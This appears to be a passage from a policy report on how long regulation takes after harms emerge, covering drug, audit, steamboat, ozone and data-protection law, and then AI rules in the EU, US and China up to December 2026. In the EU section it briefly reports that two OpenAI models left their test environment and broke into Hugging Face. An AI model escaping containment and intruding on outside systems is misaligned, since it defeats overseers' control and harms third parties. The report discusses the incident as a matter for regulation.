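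The Act is still the basis of American drug regulation. Congress strengthened it in 1962, again by passing a pending bill after a drug disaster, this time involving thalidomide, a sedative that had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* criticizes Congress for adopting animal testing "in haste" in 1938, although animals predict human reactions poorly. The original clause required safety investigations without specifying animals, but animal tests became standard. Congress explicitly allowed alternatives in 2022.

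### Sarbanes-Oxley

The energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Eight months later, on 30 July 2002, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a board to inspect auditors. The House had passed a milder bill in April. The stricter Senate version had uncertain prospects until 25 June, when the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the bill three weeks later with no votes against.

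The idea of regulating auditors was much older. In 1976 a Senate subcommittee's staff recommended that the federal government set auditing standards, and in 1978 Representative John Moss introduced a bill to create a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. The accounting firms defeated these proposals. As late as 2000 they got the SEC to soften its limits on the consulting work they could sell to companies they audited. But in June 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice, and the profession had few defenders left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

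Sarbanes-Oxley met the durability test in July 2012, ten years after it was enacted and after a change of governing party in 2009. Congress has exempted smaller companies from one of its most expensive audit requirements. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the audit oversight board the law created and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan.

### The steamboat law that failed

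On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati. About 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. A federal steamboat safety act became law 73 days later, but Congress had been considering the subject since 1824. The Act was much vaguer than the detailed rules the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had proposed in 1836 after government-funded experiments on boilers.

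*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) explains why the Act failed. It required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe and that boats carried "suitable" lifeboats, but it defined neither term. Federal judges, who were rarely experts on steam engines, appointed the inspectors. The judges could not choose anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which excluded many of the people who understood them. Standards therefore varied from place to place. When the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River in July 1852, it had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died.

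Congress passed a stronger act 33 days after that wreck. It specified boiler materials and required pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers, but local officials still did most of the enforcement. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi, probably killing more than 1,700 people. Congress set up a central inspection service in 1871, and the Coast Guard now does its work.

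The 1838 Act was in force for fourteen years and survived a change of governing party in 1841, so it would pass the durability test. But it was never a comprehensive regime, because no public body was responsible for enforcing it consistently. It lasted partly because it was easy to comply with.

### Montreal, Vienna and Kyoto

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed international controls in 1983, and British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985. The last round of talks took only nine months, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis.

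A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, opposed controls in the 1970s but backed international limits in 1986. It already faced restrictions in the United States and could hope to sell substitutes.

The protocol is still in force and has become much stricter. Some of the substitutes, known as HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses this as an example of environmental treaties working against each other. Governments agreed to phase HFCs down in 2016.

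The International Atomic Energy Agency took less than four years to set up. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. An earlier and more ambitious American plan, which Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before any such authority existed, the Americans wanted the authority first, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

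The agency was created eleven years after Baruch's plan and was far weaker than the one he proposed. At first it inspected only the facilities and materials that governments agreed to put under its supervision. Broader inspections came in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They continue today, but governments can refuse to cooperate, and North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009.

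The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, was slower than the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in less than 16 months. Cihon and colleagues count three years of negotiation and another eight before Kyoto took effect, though the second period, from December 1997 to February 2005, was nearer seven. The protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions, so after the United States withdrew in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Despite the slow start, Kyoto's targets did not last. The second round became legally binding on 31 December 2020, the day that round expired.

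The number of countries involved explains part of the difference. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries agreed on a 26% cut in tariffs within eight months in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. Only 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day, while about 160 took part in the talks at Kyoto.

| Rule | Trigger | Time from trigger | Earliest formal proposal before the trigger | What survives |
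|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | *Moselle* explosion | 73 days | 14 years | Replaced in 1852 |
| Drug law, 1938 | Elixir deaths | 8 months | 4 years, but none for the new-drug clause | In force, strengthened in 1962 |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Hiroshima | 12 months | Draft bill, less than a month | Civilian control |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Enron's bankruptcy | 8 months | About 25 years | In force, with exemptions |
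| Circuit breakers, 2010 | Flash crash | 5 weeks | Market-wide version in use for 22 years | Permanent price limits |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Report of the ozone hole | 28 months | 2 years | In force, much stricter |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Eisenhower's speech | 43 months | 7 years | Still operating |

### What made them quick

The Atomic Energy Act, the new-drug clause and the circuit breakers came closest to being made quickly from scratch, but each built on earlier work. Officials had secretly drafted an atomic energy bill, the new-drug clause went into a nearly finished bill, and the exchanges adapted an existing rule.

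A ready draft helps explain how Congress could act within months of a disaster, but not why it acted at all. The drug bill had been pending for four years when the elixir went on sale. Campaigners against acid rain also had bills ready, but those bills failed for most of a decade. In the steamboat case, Congress ignored a detailed proposal and passed a worse one.

Government control of the technology explains the Atomic Energy Act better than the other factors do. It removed the usual opponent of regulation, a company with a product to defend. But the American monopoly on the bomb made an international agreement harder, because the Soviet Union would not accept controls while only the United States had the weapon.

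The industry's position is the best explanation of the three. The exchanges wanted the circuit breakers, DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, and auditors had lost their credibility by July 2002, much as car makers had in 1966. The drug law fits less well because its opponents were still powerful, but they tried to narrow the bill rather than defeat it. Cavers thought this was because their sales depended on consumers' goodwill and defeating the bill would only have led to another campaign. Tobacco companies had fewer such worries and held off a comprehensive law for 45 years.

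This explanation is most convincing when the industry changed its position before the law passed, as DuPont did, because it is easy to call an industry weak after it has lost. Industry support also tends to depend on what a rule costs. After the same crash, and with much the same industry, the SEC got its trading pauses in five weeks but its database took ten years.

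## What do the durations show side by side?

In the five contested fields, comprehensive regimes took between 10 and 45 years from the first organised demand, and American privacy campaigners are still waiting for one after 53 years. Finance produced four separate laws, and the table uses securities regulation because it took 15 years, which is near the middle of the four durations.

| Field | First warning | Organised demand | First binding rule | Comprehensive regime | Durability test |
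|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco (US) | 1950 | 1964 | July 1965 | June 2009 | June 2019 |
| Car safety (US) | About 1936 | July 1956 or March 1965 | By 1961 | September 1966 | September 1976 |
| Acid rain (US) | 1967 in Europe, 1972 in North America | August 1980 or about 1982 | November 1990 | November 1990 | November 2000 |
| Finance (US securities) | 1910 | 1919 | March 1911 | June 1934 | January 1953 |
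| Data protection (Europe) | January 1968 | February 1975 | October 1970 | October 1995 | October 2005 |
| Data protection (US) | July 1966 | July 1973 | October 1970 | None by December 2026 | Not yet applicable |

Organised demand itself was slow to appear. It came 7 to 20 years after the first warning, and car safety took the longest.

### First rules and full regimes

The next table converts the dates into durations in years. It uses the earlier of the two dates for organised demand and the North American date for the first warning about acid rain.

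| Field | First warning to comprehensive regime | Organised demand to first binding rule | Organised demand to comprehensive regime | First binding rule to comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 59 | 1½ | 45 | 44 |
| Car safety | 30 | 5 or less | 10 | 5 or more |
| Acid rain | 18 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Securities | 24 | Rule came 8 years before demand | 15 | 23 |
| Data protection (Europe) | 28 | Rule came 4 years before demand | 21 | 25 |
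| Data protection (US) | Over 60 | Rule came 3 years before demand | Over 53 | Over 56 |

In half of the rows, the first binding rule came before organised demand, partly because of how the two are defined. A first rule can come from a single state, such as Kansas or Hesse, while the demand that starts the count is for a law covering the whole country or the whole European Community. If only federal rules counted, securities would have no first rule until the Securities Act of May 1933.

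Even allowing for that, an early rule was a poor sign that a full regime was near. The time between them ranged from zero for acid rain to 44 years for tobacco. Some first rules helped later regulation, as when New York's seat belt law made car makers readier to accept one national standard. The 1965 Act that required a label on cigarettes hindered it by blocking stronger warnings. To judge how far a field has come, it helps to look at how its first rule affects later ones, particularly whether it takes powers away from states or agencies.

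### Does the framework's decade fit?

Every row fits Sabatier's claim that most policy cycles last at least a decade. His cycle starts when a problem emerges, and the time from first warning to comprehensive regime alone was 18 years or more. But a ten-year minimum fits both an 18-year history and a 60-year one, so it is little help for predicting how long a campaign will last.

The shorter stretch, from organised demand to a law, took at least ten years only if the count starts early. Car safety and acid rain each took ten years and a few months from the earlier of their two start dates. From the later dates, car safety took 17 months and acid rain about eight years, and the consumer finance bureau took between one and three years. A decade is too short as a typical figure, since the median of the five finished cases is 15 years.

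The evidence is stronger for the related hypothesis that allies and opponents stay much the same for a decade or so. The big cigarette makers stayed united from 1953 until Liggett broke away in 1996, and the coal states and the northeastern states argued over acid rain throughout the 1980s.

All five finished cases took more than one of the framework's four paths to major change. The classification below is a matter of judgement, especially for tobacco.

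| Field | What opened the way | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Leaked documents, research on secondhand smoke, settlements with the states, the 2008 election | All four |
| Car safety | General Motors' investigation of Nader, crash research | Internal event, learning |
| Acid rain | The 1988 election, Mitchell's talks with the White House | External event, negotiated agreement |
| Securities | The crash and Pecora's inquiry, the 1932 election | Internal event, external event |
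| Data protection (Europe) | The single market programme, five years of talks between governments | External event, negotiated agreement |

Internal events such as scandals appear in three of the five cases. In the published cases that Pierce, Peterson and Hicks reviewed, researchers found them in only a tenth of policy changes. One reason for the difference may be that famous policy fights tend to involve well-known scandals.

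The paths explain how a law passed better than when it passed. In American tobacco policy, there had been years of learning by 1964, damaging leaks by 1995 and a negotiated settlement in 1998, but Congress didn't pass a law until 2009. Weible and Nohrstedt say it is an open question when a series of events builds enough momentum for a coalition to win a major change.

### A yearly chance of success

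The chance that a campaign wins a comprehensive regime in a given year can summarize all six histories in one number. If that chance stays the same however long a campaign has been running, the best estimate of it is the number of campaigns that succeeded divided by the total years campaigners spent waiting.

The finished cases took 10, 10, 15, 21 and 45 years, a total of 101. American privacy is a censored case, so it adds 53 years of waiting but no success. That gives five successes in 154 years, or 3.2% a year. The chance of five straight years without success is 0.968^5, or about 0.85, so the chance of success within five years is about 15%. Within ten years it is about 28%.

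Leaving out the privacy campaign because it is unfinished would be a mistake, since dropping the slowest case would by itself raise the yearly chance to 5% and the chance within ten years to 40%. The median is easier to correct, because a case that has already lasted 53 years must be at the long end. The median of all six cases is therefore 18 years, halfway between 15 and 21.

The result also depends on when each count starts and which laws are included. One alternative is to count acid rain from 1972, European data protection from Hesse's act in 1970, and securities regulation from the Kansas law of 1911 to the Securities Act of 1933. The five finished cases then take 10, 18, 22, 25 and 45 years, with a median of 22. One could also count all four financial laws separately, using 25 years for deposit insurance and one for the consumer bureau.

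| Version | Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates, with US privacy | 3.2% | 15% | 28% |
| Finished cases only | 5.0% | 22% | 40% |
| Earlier start dates, with US privacy | 2.9% | 14% | 25% |
| All four financial laws, with US privacy | 4.1% | 19% | 34% |

The three versions that include privacy are fairly close, but this offers limited reassurance because tobacco and American privacy supply 98 of the 154 years in the main version, so moving the other start dates hardly matters. Dropping privacy matters much more, as the second row shows. Dropping tobacco would remove a success along with its 45 years, so the yearly chance would rise only to 3.7%. Even if the six histories were a random sample, five successes are too few to estimate the yearly chance precisely. The usual 95% range runs from about 1% to nearly 8% a year, or from 10% to more than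 50% within ten years.

The five cases are not a random sample. They omit harms that were settled quickly, which makes regulation look slower than it is. They also omit campaigns that faded away, which makes it look faster, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The assumption of a constant chance is also wrong. The chance of a federal car safety law was tiny in 1957, when the House subcommittee had just declined to recommend one, and very high in the spring of 1966. A yearly average hides this change. For all these reasons, the percentages only illustrate the arithmetic and cannot support a forecast about AI or anything else.

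### Late action by selection

The same problem is more severe in a much larger set of histories, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It covers 14 hazards and examines the same questions for each, including when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. Asbestos is the best known. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring people, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. The European Union followed a year later.

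For asbestos, a hundred years is a fair figure for the time from warning to ban. It should not be compared with the time other fields took to reach their first binding rules, because Britain made its first rules on dust in asbestos factories in 1931. At the other extreme, the European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about CFCs to 1974, only 13 years before the Montreal Protocol.

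The agency chose all 14 cases because people had once wrongly thought the agent or activity harmless. The cases can therefore show how bad delay can get, but not how common it is. Most of the people who wrote the chapters had taken part in the events they described, as the agency acknowledged. For example, Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs.

The editors also looked for the opposite error, where a government regulated something that proved safe. They asked industry representatives for examples but found none they considered suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, and the European Environment Agency reports that only four were in fact false alarms. This is decent evidence that critics of regulation often call a warning a false alarm too soon. It does not mean that 95% of all warnings are correct,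 because the review covered only cases where somebody had accused regulators or scientists of overreacting, and would have missed warnings that everyone forgot.

The agency's explanations for delay fit the five fields fairly well. One is that by the time scientists confirm a harm, the technology has often changed, and people assume the new version is safe. Another is that owners of expensive plants want to earn back their investment before anyone makes them change. American electricity companies had that reason to keep their old coal plants running through the 1980s. A third is that when a product dominates its market, as asbestos and CFCs did, others have less reason to develop substitutes, so regulators have fewer alternatives to offer.

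### What happens to a random sample of issues

Political scientists have avoided the selection problem, at least for short periods. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) wanted to sample everything that interest groups in Washington work on, including issues that lead to no policy change. They drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection. Then they asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays clinical social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

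| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Most campaigns for change achieved nothing within four years. Those that succeeded usually won large changes, which fits Baumgartner's own theory that long periods of little change are interrupted by sudden bursts of it.

Significant change on 27 of 98 issues in four years is more than twice the rate of about 12% that the five fields would suggest. But the two figures measure different things. Many of the 98 issues were small, and significant change could mean less government as well as more, as with repeal of the estate tax. Few of the campaigns sought anything as large as a new regulatory regime. On about two-thirds of the issues, lobbying had begun before the period in which the team first identified them, so the four years don't cover the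 whole time since the first demand.

The yearly chance of policy change also may not be constant. Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues (31%) in the first two years, but on only 10 of the remaining 68 (15%) in the next two. The most likely explanation is that the easy issues were settled first. If the same is true over longer periods, a campaign that has already failed for twenty years has worse prospects than the average suggests, unless something changes.

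The president might change them. The administration pushed for change on 12 of the issues, and significant change followed on 8 of them within four years. It defended existing policy on 18, and significant change followed on 3. Baumgartner and colleagues treat the president's influence as a cause, though presidents may also prefer to join fights they expect to win. Either way, the result matches the acid rain case, where bills failed for ten years until a president wanted one. Money mattered less than most people would expect, mainly because rich organisations usually faced rich opponents. In the 12 cases where the side seeking change had a large advantage in resources, it got some change in 5.

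Lobbying continued on 87 of the 98 issues after the first two years, so most of these were censored cases too. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same issues to see whether the winners are still winning. Twenty years is much closer to the time tobacco or privacy campaigners have needed.

### Campaigns that lose, and laws that stay

Referendums show what happens over a longer period after a defeat. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had passed or rejected since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Luck plays a large part in votes this close, so the policies that just passed should otherwise resemble those that just failed. Any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote.

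A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed policies later became law, mostly in the first few years or decades, after which the share in force levelled off.

A constant yearly chance of 3.2% does not fit this evidence. It would mean that 96% of campaigns succeed within a hundred years, yet more than 60% of the narrowly rejected policies were not in force after that long, even though they had come within a few percentage points of winning. Some may have passed and later been repealed, but the gap is too large for repeals alone to explain. Many campaigns never win, and the 3.2% estimate leaves them out because it is based on five campaigns that won and one that is still under way.

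Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention once the vote is over. He found little evidence that voters come to support a policy because it is already in place. The first result seems to matter less where there is more room to bargain over the details, as with taxes or bills in Congress, because a failed proposal often comes back in a weaker form. Comprehensive regulation usually leaves that kind of room. His data also record whether a policy is legally in force but not how strictly it is enforced, so the consumer finance bureau would count as a survivor regardless of how much enforcement it does.

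Studies of repeal in Congress suggest the same. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about two every three years. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes their method as survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Repeal became more likely as the coalition that passed a law lost office, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart. The durability test requires a change of governing party for much the same reason, since a law's survival while its supporters hold power is weak evidence that it will last.

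The other half of the test, ten years in force, looks less reliable. In an earlier study, Ragusa followed landmark laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress first repealed any part of them. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* explains that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then declined steadily, so a law that has just passed the test is at about the age when repeal is most likely.

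Repealing part of a law is much easier than repealing all of it, and large laws have many parts. Before the 2010 elections, Ragusa estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision of that year's health care law if Republicans won only the House. They did, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a clause on business tax forms and left the rest in place. Congress similarly repealed most of Dodd-Frank's section on banks' derivatives after four years.

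Some laws expire without needing to be repealed. Barke and Gurley report that about 40% of the laws Congress now enacts are temporary, lasting from a few weeks to ten years or more. None of the regimes in the main table had an expiry date, so their survival is weak evidence of how a temporary law would have fared.

If regulation had to last twenty years instead of ten to pass the test, the period of greatest risk would be well in the past by then. Car safety, acid rain and securities regulation would pass, as would European data protection if the GDPR counts as a continuation of the 1995 directive. The Tobacco Control Act, now 17 years old, could not pass until June 2029.

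## How far has AI regulation come, counted the same way?

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, a little over seven years after the European Parliament first asked for legislation on robots and AI. Car safety and acid rain, the quickest of the five older fields, took ten years, counted the same lenient way. But the Act's most extensive duties do not start until December 2027, and neither the United States nor China has a comparable law.

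### Where the count could start

AI causes several kinds of harm, and people noticed them at different times. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a London medical school had screened applicants with a computer program that marked down women and people with non-European names. Warnings about very advanced AI are older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that people would need it to be docile enough to tell them how to control it.

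Good's article is hard to count as a first warning because he was reasoning about machines that nobody could build. The open letter of January 2015 fits better. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from powerful technology, organised the letter, and thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. The letter called for research on making AI safe and beneficial but not for binding rules, so it counts as a first warning rather than organised demand.

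The ethics guidelines that followed do not count as organised demand either. Percy and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found 84 sets of them, 88% published after 2016. Companies and governments wrote most of them as voluntary guidance. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules while regulators elsewhere mostly stayed with guidelines and recommendations.

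The Future of Life Institute's second letter, in March 2023, went much further. It asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and called for new regulators. Senate hearings on AI regulation began that May. It is therefore reasonable to start the count for the United States in 2023.

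In Europe the demand came earlier. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on robotics, mainly about who pays when a robot causes damage. In October 2020 it asked for a regulation on AI more generally, and a strict count would start with that request.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the AI Act of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Good's article | 1965 | 59 years |
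| First open letter | January 2015 | 9 years |
| Ethics guidelines start to multiply | 2016 | About 8 years |
| European Parliament asks for a robotics law | February 2017 | 7 years |
| Commission appoints an expert group on AI | June 2018 | 6 years |
| European Parliament asks for an AI regulation | October 2020 | Under 4 years |
| Second open letter | March 2023 | 15 months |

Rules for the kind of system that worried the signatories of the 2023 letter came quickly. The last row looks odd because the Commission had proposed the Act two years before the letter, but that proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Parliament and the national governments added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

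### The AI Act and its postponement

The European Commission's expert group published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, sets rules for general-purpose models, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Its longest chapter covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers. Companies that sell these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

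Those high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

The official reason was that neither the standards bodies nor national governments were ready. A company that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline,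 according to a parliamentary briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

Besides changing dates, the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether many products count as high-risk, and moved machinery to separate rules. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

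Another clause could matter for longer. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 treated old power stations similarly, and owners kept them running for decades. AI products change much faster than power stations, so the exemption will probably matter less, but it still rewards companies for launching before December 2027.

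Critics disagree about whether the Act needed a delay or a rewrite. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If that is right, the same complaints will return in 2027. The airbag rule is the worrying precedent, because its early postponements also had technical reasons and the government later withdrew it. But a transportation secretary acting alone could move the airbag deadline, while another delay to the AI Act would need a vote in Parliament and the agreement of national governments.

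### What is binding in Europe in December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the dates after the amendment. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds the later deadline for older general-purpose models.

| Rule | Applies from | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
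| Measures to support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025, loosened in July 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models launched since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Yes |
| The same duties for models launched earlier | 2 August 2027 | Generally no |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Yes |
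| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 | No |

The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's newest ban, on AI nudification tools, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). National authorities have to enforce much of the Act, but not all of them can. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

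The strictest rules for AI models apply to developers of the most advanced systems, who must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order changes, impose fines and take a model off the market. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

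In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards.

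It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A model that escapes from a closed test does not fit clearly into either category. If the Commission or the courts decide that the Act does not cover such models, the Act will be hard to call a comprehensive regime for the dangers of advanced AI, even if it remains one for hiring software and deepfakes.

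### Did AI move twice as fast as data protection?

Percy and colleagues argued in October 2021 that AI had gone from principles to an EU proposal about twice as fast as data protection. By their count, data protection took fifteen years, from the OECD's guidelines of 1980 to the directive of 1995, while AI took two, from the OECD's AI principles of 2019 to the Commission's proposal of April 2021. They discounted the gap because the OECD may have acted late on data protection and early on AI.

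The data protection count ends in 1995, when the EU adopted the directive, but the AI count ends in 2021, when the AI Act was only a proposal. The Commission had proposed the data protection directive in 1990.

| Stretch | Data protection | AI | How AI compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles to Commission proposal | 10 years | 2 years | 5 times as fast |
| OECD principles to adopted law | 15 years | 5 years | 3 times as fast |
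| Parliament's first request to adopted law | 21 years | 7 years | 3 times as fast |
| Adopted law to full application | 3 years | 4 years | Slower |
| Parliament's first request to full application | 24 years | 11½ years | Twice as fast |

"Twice as fast" is about right, but over a longer period than the claim was meant to cover, and only if the EU keeps to August 2028. The advantage came early on. In 1975 the European Community had hardly any experience of regulating technology and still needed unanimity, whereas by 2021 the EU had majority voting and the GDPR as a model.

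Percy and colleagues also worried that such speed raised the risk of ineffective regulation. The missing standards partly support this concern, because legislators fixed the dates before anyone had written the technical detail. But waiting might not have helped. The standards bodies received a formal request only because the Act was coming, and they still took more than three years to publish the first standard.

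### The United States

The states have acted first, as they did with investment fraud. They had one AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). Many are narrow, such as those on election deepfakes.

California passed the first state law on the most advanced models in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stronger bill. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They do not need anyone's approval to release a model. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

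Colorado tried something closer to the European approach. Its act of May 2024 would have made companies take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026, two years after passing it and before it took effect.

Companies want Congress to override state AI laws, as they do with privacy laws. In 2025 the House voted to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause 99 to 1. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and its sponsors also wanted uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national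 rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

By December the position had reversed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. In September a coalition of safety, consumer and civic groups, including ARI, had written to the Senate to demand binding federal standards that left states free to go further (ARI, 2026). The coalition was in effect refusing the kind of bargain that Congress struck over cigarette labels in 1965. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres.

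All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

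None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 is close to becoming law. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

The executive branch has moved much faster. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used a defence production law to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump issued his own order, which asks developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep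 sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Like the stock market's circuit breakers in 2010, the export controls came quickly because the agency responsible already had the power to impose them. But the order covered only one company and two models, and officials lifted it in under three weeks without a vote. It showed that the government can stop a release, but it created no general duty and didn't specify what would make another developer's model acceptable.

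### China

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, 258 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, protect users' personal information, label some AI-generated content, and keep out illegal content, including anything that threatens the state. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

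Counting from ChatGPT exaggerates the speed a little, as it does for Europe. The same regulator had rules for recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and finished its rules on deepfakes days before ChatGPT came out. It also didn't need a legislature to vote on its rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, had called for AI laws and regulations in July 2017, so organised demand came almost five years before the first binding rule.

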